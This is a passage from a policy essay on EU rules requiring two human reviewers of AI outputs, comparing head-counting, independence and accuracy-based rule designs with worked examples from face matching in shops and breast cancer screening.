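Reviewers can be tested with planted cases during live operation. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that security screeners inspect and tells them immediately whether they caught each one. A shop could mix known false matches with real alerts and reveal them after both reviewers had answered, before anyone approached a shopper. This would avoid the danger that led AESIA to limit planted errors to test environments.

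The number of cases needed is a bigger obstacle. To be 95% confident that a pair accepts fewer than 5% of false matches, a regulator would have to see it reject about 60 false matches in a row. A pair that really accepted 4% would pass that test less than one time in ten, so a fair test would need many more cases. Langer and colleagues say nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

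### The case for letting AI count

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto question the assumption in EU law that people are trustworthy and machines are not. They warn that lawmakers may protect flawed practices just because humans carry them out, and overlook improvements from well-designed automation.

Staff shortages make this a practical concern. If a clinic has one radiologist where the rule requires two, either women wait longer or the second reader hurries. The EDPS's advice to limit each operator's workload is sensible, but the same number of cases then needs more people. One careful reader and a good program may protect patients better than a rule that a clinic can meet only by rushing.

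Software is also more consistent than people. A program with fixed settings gives the same result for the same image at any time of day, but it also repeats its mistakes. A shopper who looks like someone on the watchlist may set off an alert on every visit, whereas if one employee confused the two, another might notice the difference.

The strongest argument for letting AI be one of the two checkers is accuracy. On good photographs, the best face-matching software makes far fewer errors than ordinary staff, and in the Stockholm screening study one radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did. Software is also easier to test, because it can process thousands of cases with known answers in the time a person takes to examine a few.

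The accuracy argument for using an AI is strongest when the AI reviews a human's work. A tired radiologist and a program are likely to miss different cancers, and the radiologist remains answerable for the result. The FDA's drug manufacturing rule does not allow this arrangement for the steps it covers, though it allows a person to check a machine's work.

The argument is much weaker when one AI reviews another's work. In the earlier face-matching example, two people together accepted 4% of the system's false alerts. Suppose a second program replaces one of the people and accepts 60% of those alerts. The remaining person accepts 20%, so if their errors are unrelated, the two will together accept 12%, three times the two people's rate. To match the person it replaced, the second program must accept no more than 20% of the first program's false alerts. A regulator can learn almost nothing about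 that rate from the second program's accuracy on ordinary pairs of faces, and should therefore ask to see the two programs tested on the same difficult cases.

### Three ways to write the rule

Lawmakers could require a minimum number of people, as Article 14(5) does. They could instead require proof that the two checks are independent, whether people or AI systems perform them. Or they could require proof that the whole arrangement is accurate and make one named person responsible for it.

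| Design | What an inspector would check | Bad arrangement it would allow | Good arrangement it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count heads | Two people's names in the log | Two people who approve every alert | One careful person and an accurate program under separate control |
| Demonstrated independence | That neither reviewer saw the other's answer, who controls each one, and how often both fail on known cases | Two poor reviewers who make different mistakes | Two excellent reviewers whose few mistakes coincide |
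| Demonstrated accuracy and one accountable human | Test results for the person and software together, and the person's name | An accurate program that one insider can alter | Two competent people whose employer cannot afford the tests |

Counting people is by far the easiest design to enforce. A small shop can comply without hiring a statistician, and an inspector can spot a missing name in seconds. The other two designs need test cases with known answers, which a hospital or passport office may have but a corner shop will not. A regulator could help by supplying a shared set of cases, as long as it kept them secret from software makers.

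Suppose a chain of shops has a system that raises 1,000 false alerts a year. Under a head-counting rule, two attentive guards who each accept 20% of them would let through 40 if their errors were unrelated, and 120 if the correlation between their errors (r) were 0.5. Two guards who approved everything would let through all 1,000, with the same two approvals logged for each.

A rule that required only independence would exclude the guards who approved everything, but it would allow two poor reviewers who each accepted 40% of false alerts, as long as their errors were unrelated. Together, those reviewers would let through 160 of every 1,000 false alerts.

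Under the accuracy rule, the chain could use a second program to remove 900 of the 1,000 false alerts and one guard to check the rest. If the guard wrongly confirmed 20% to 40% of the remaining 100, 20 to 40 would get through. Even a guard who approved everything would let through only 100. But if one employee could switch off the second program, that guard would let through all 1,000. So the accuracy rule would still need two people to approve any change to the software.
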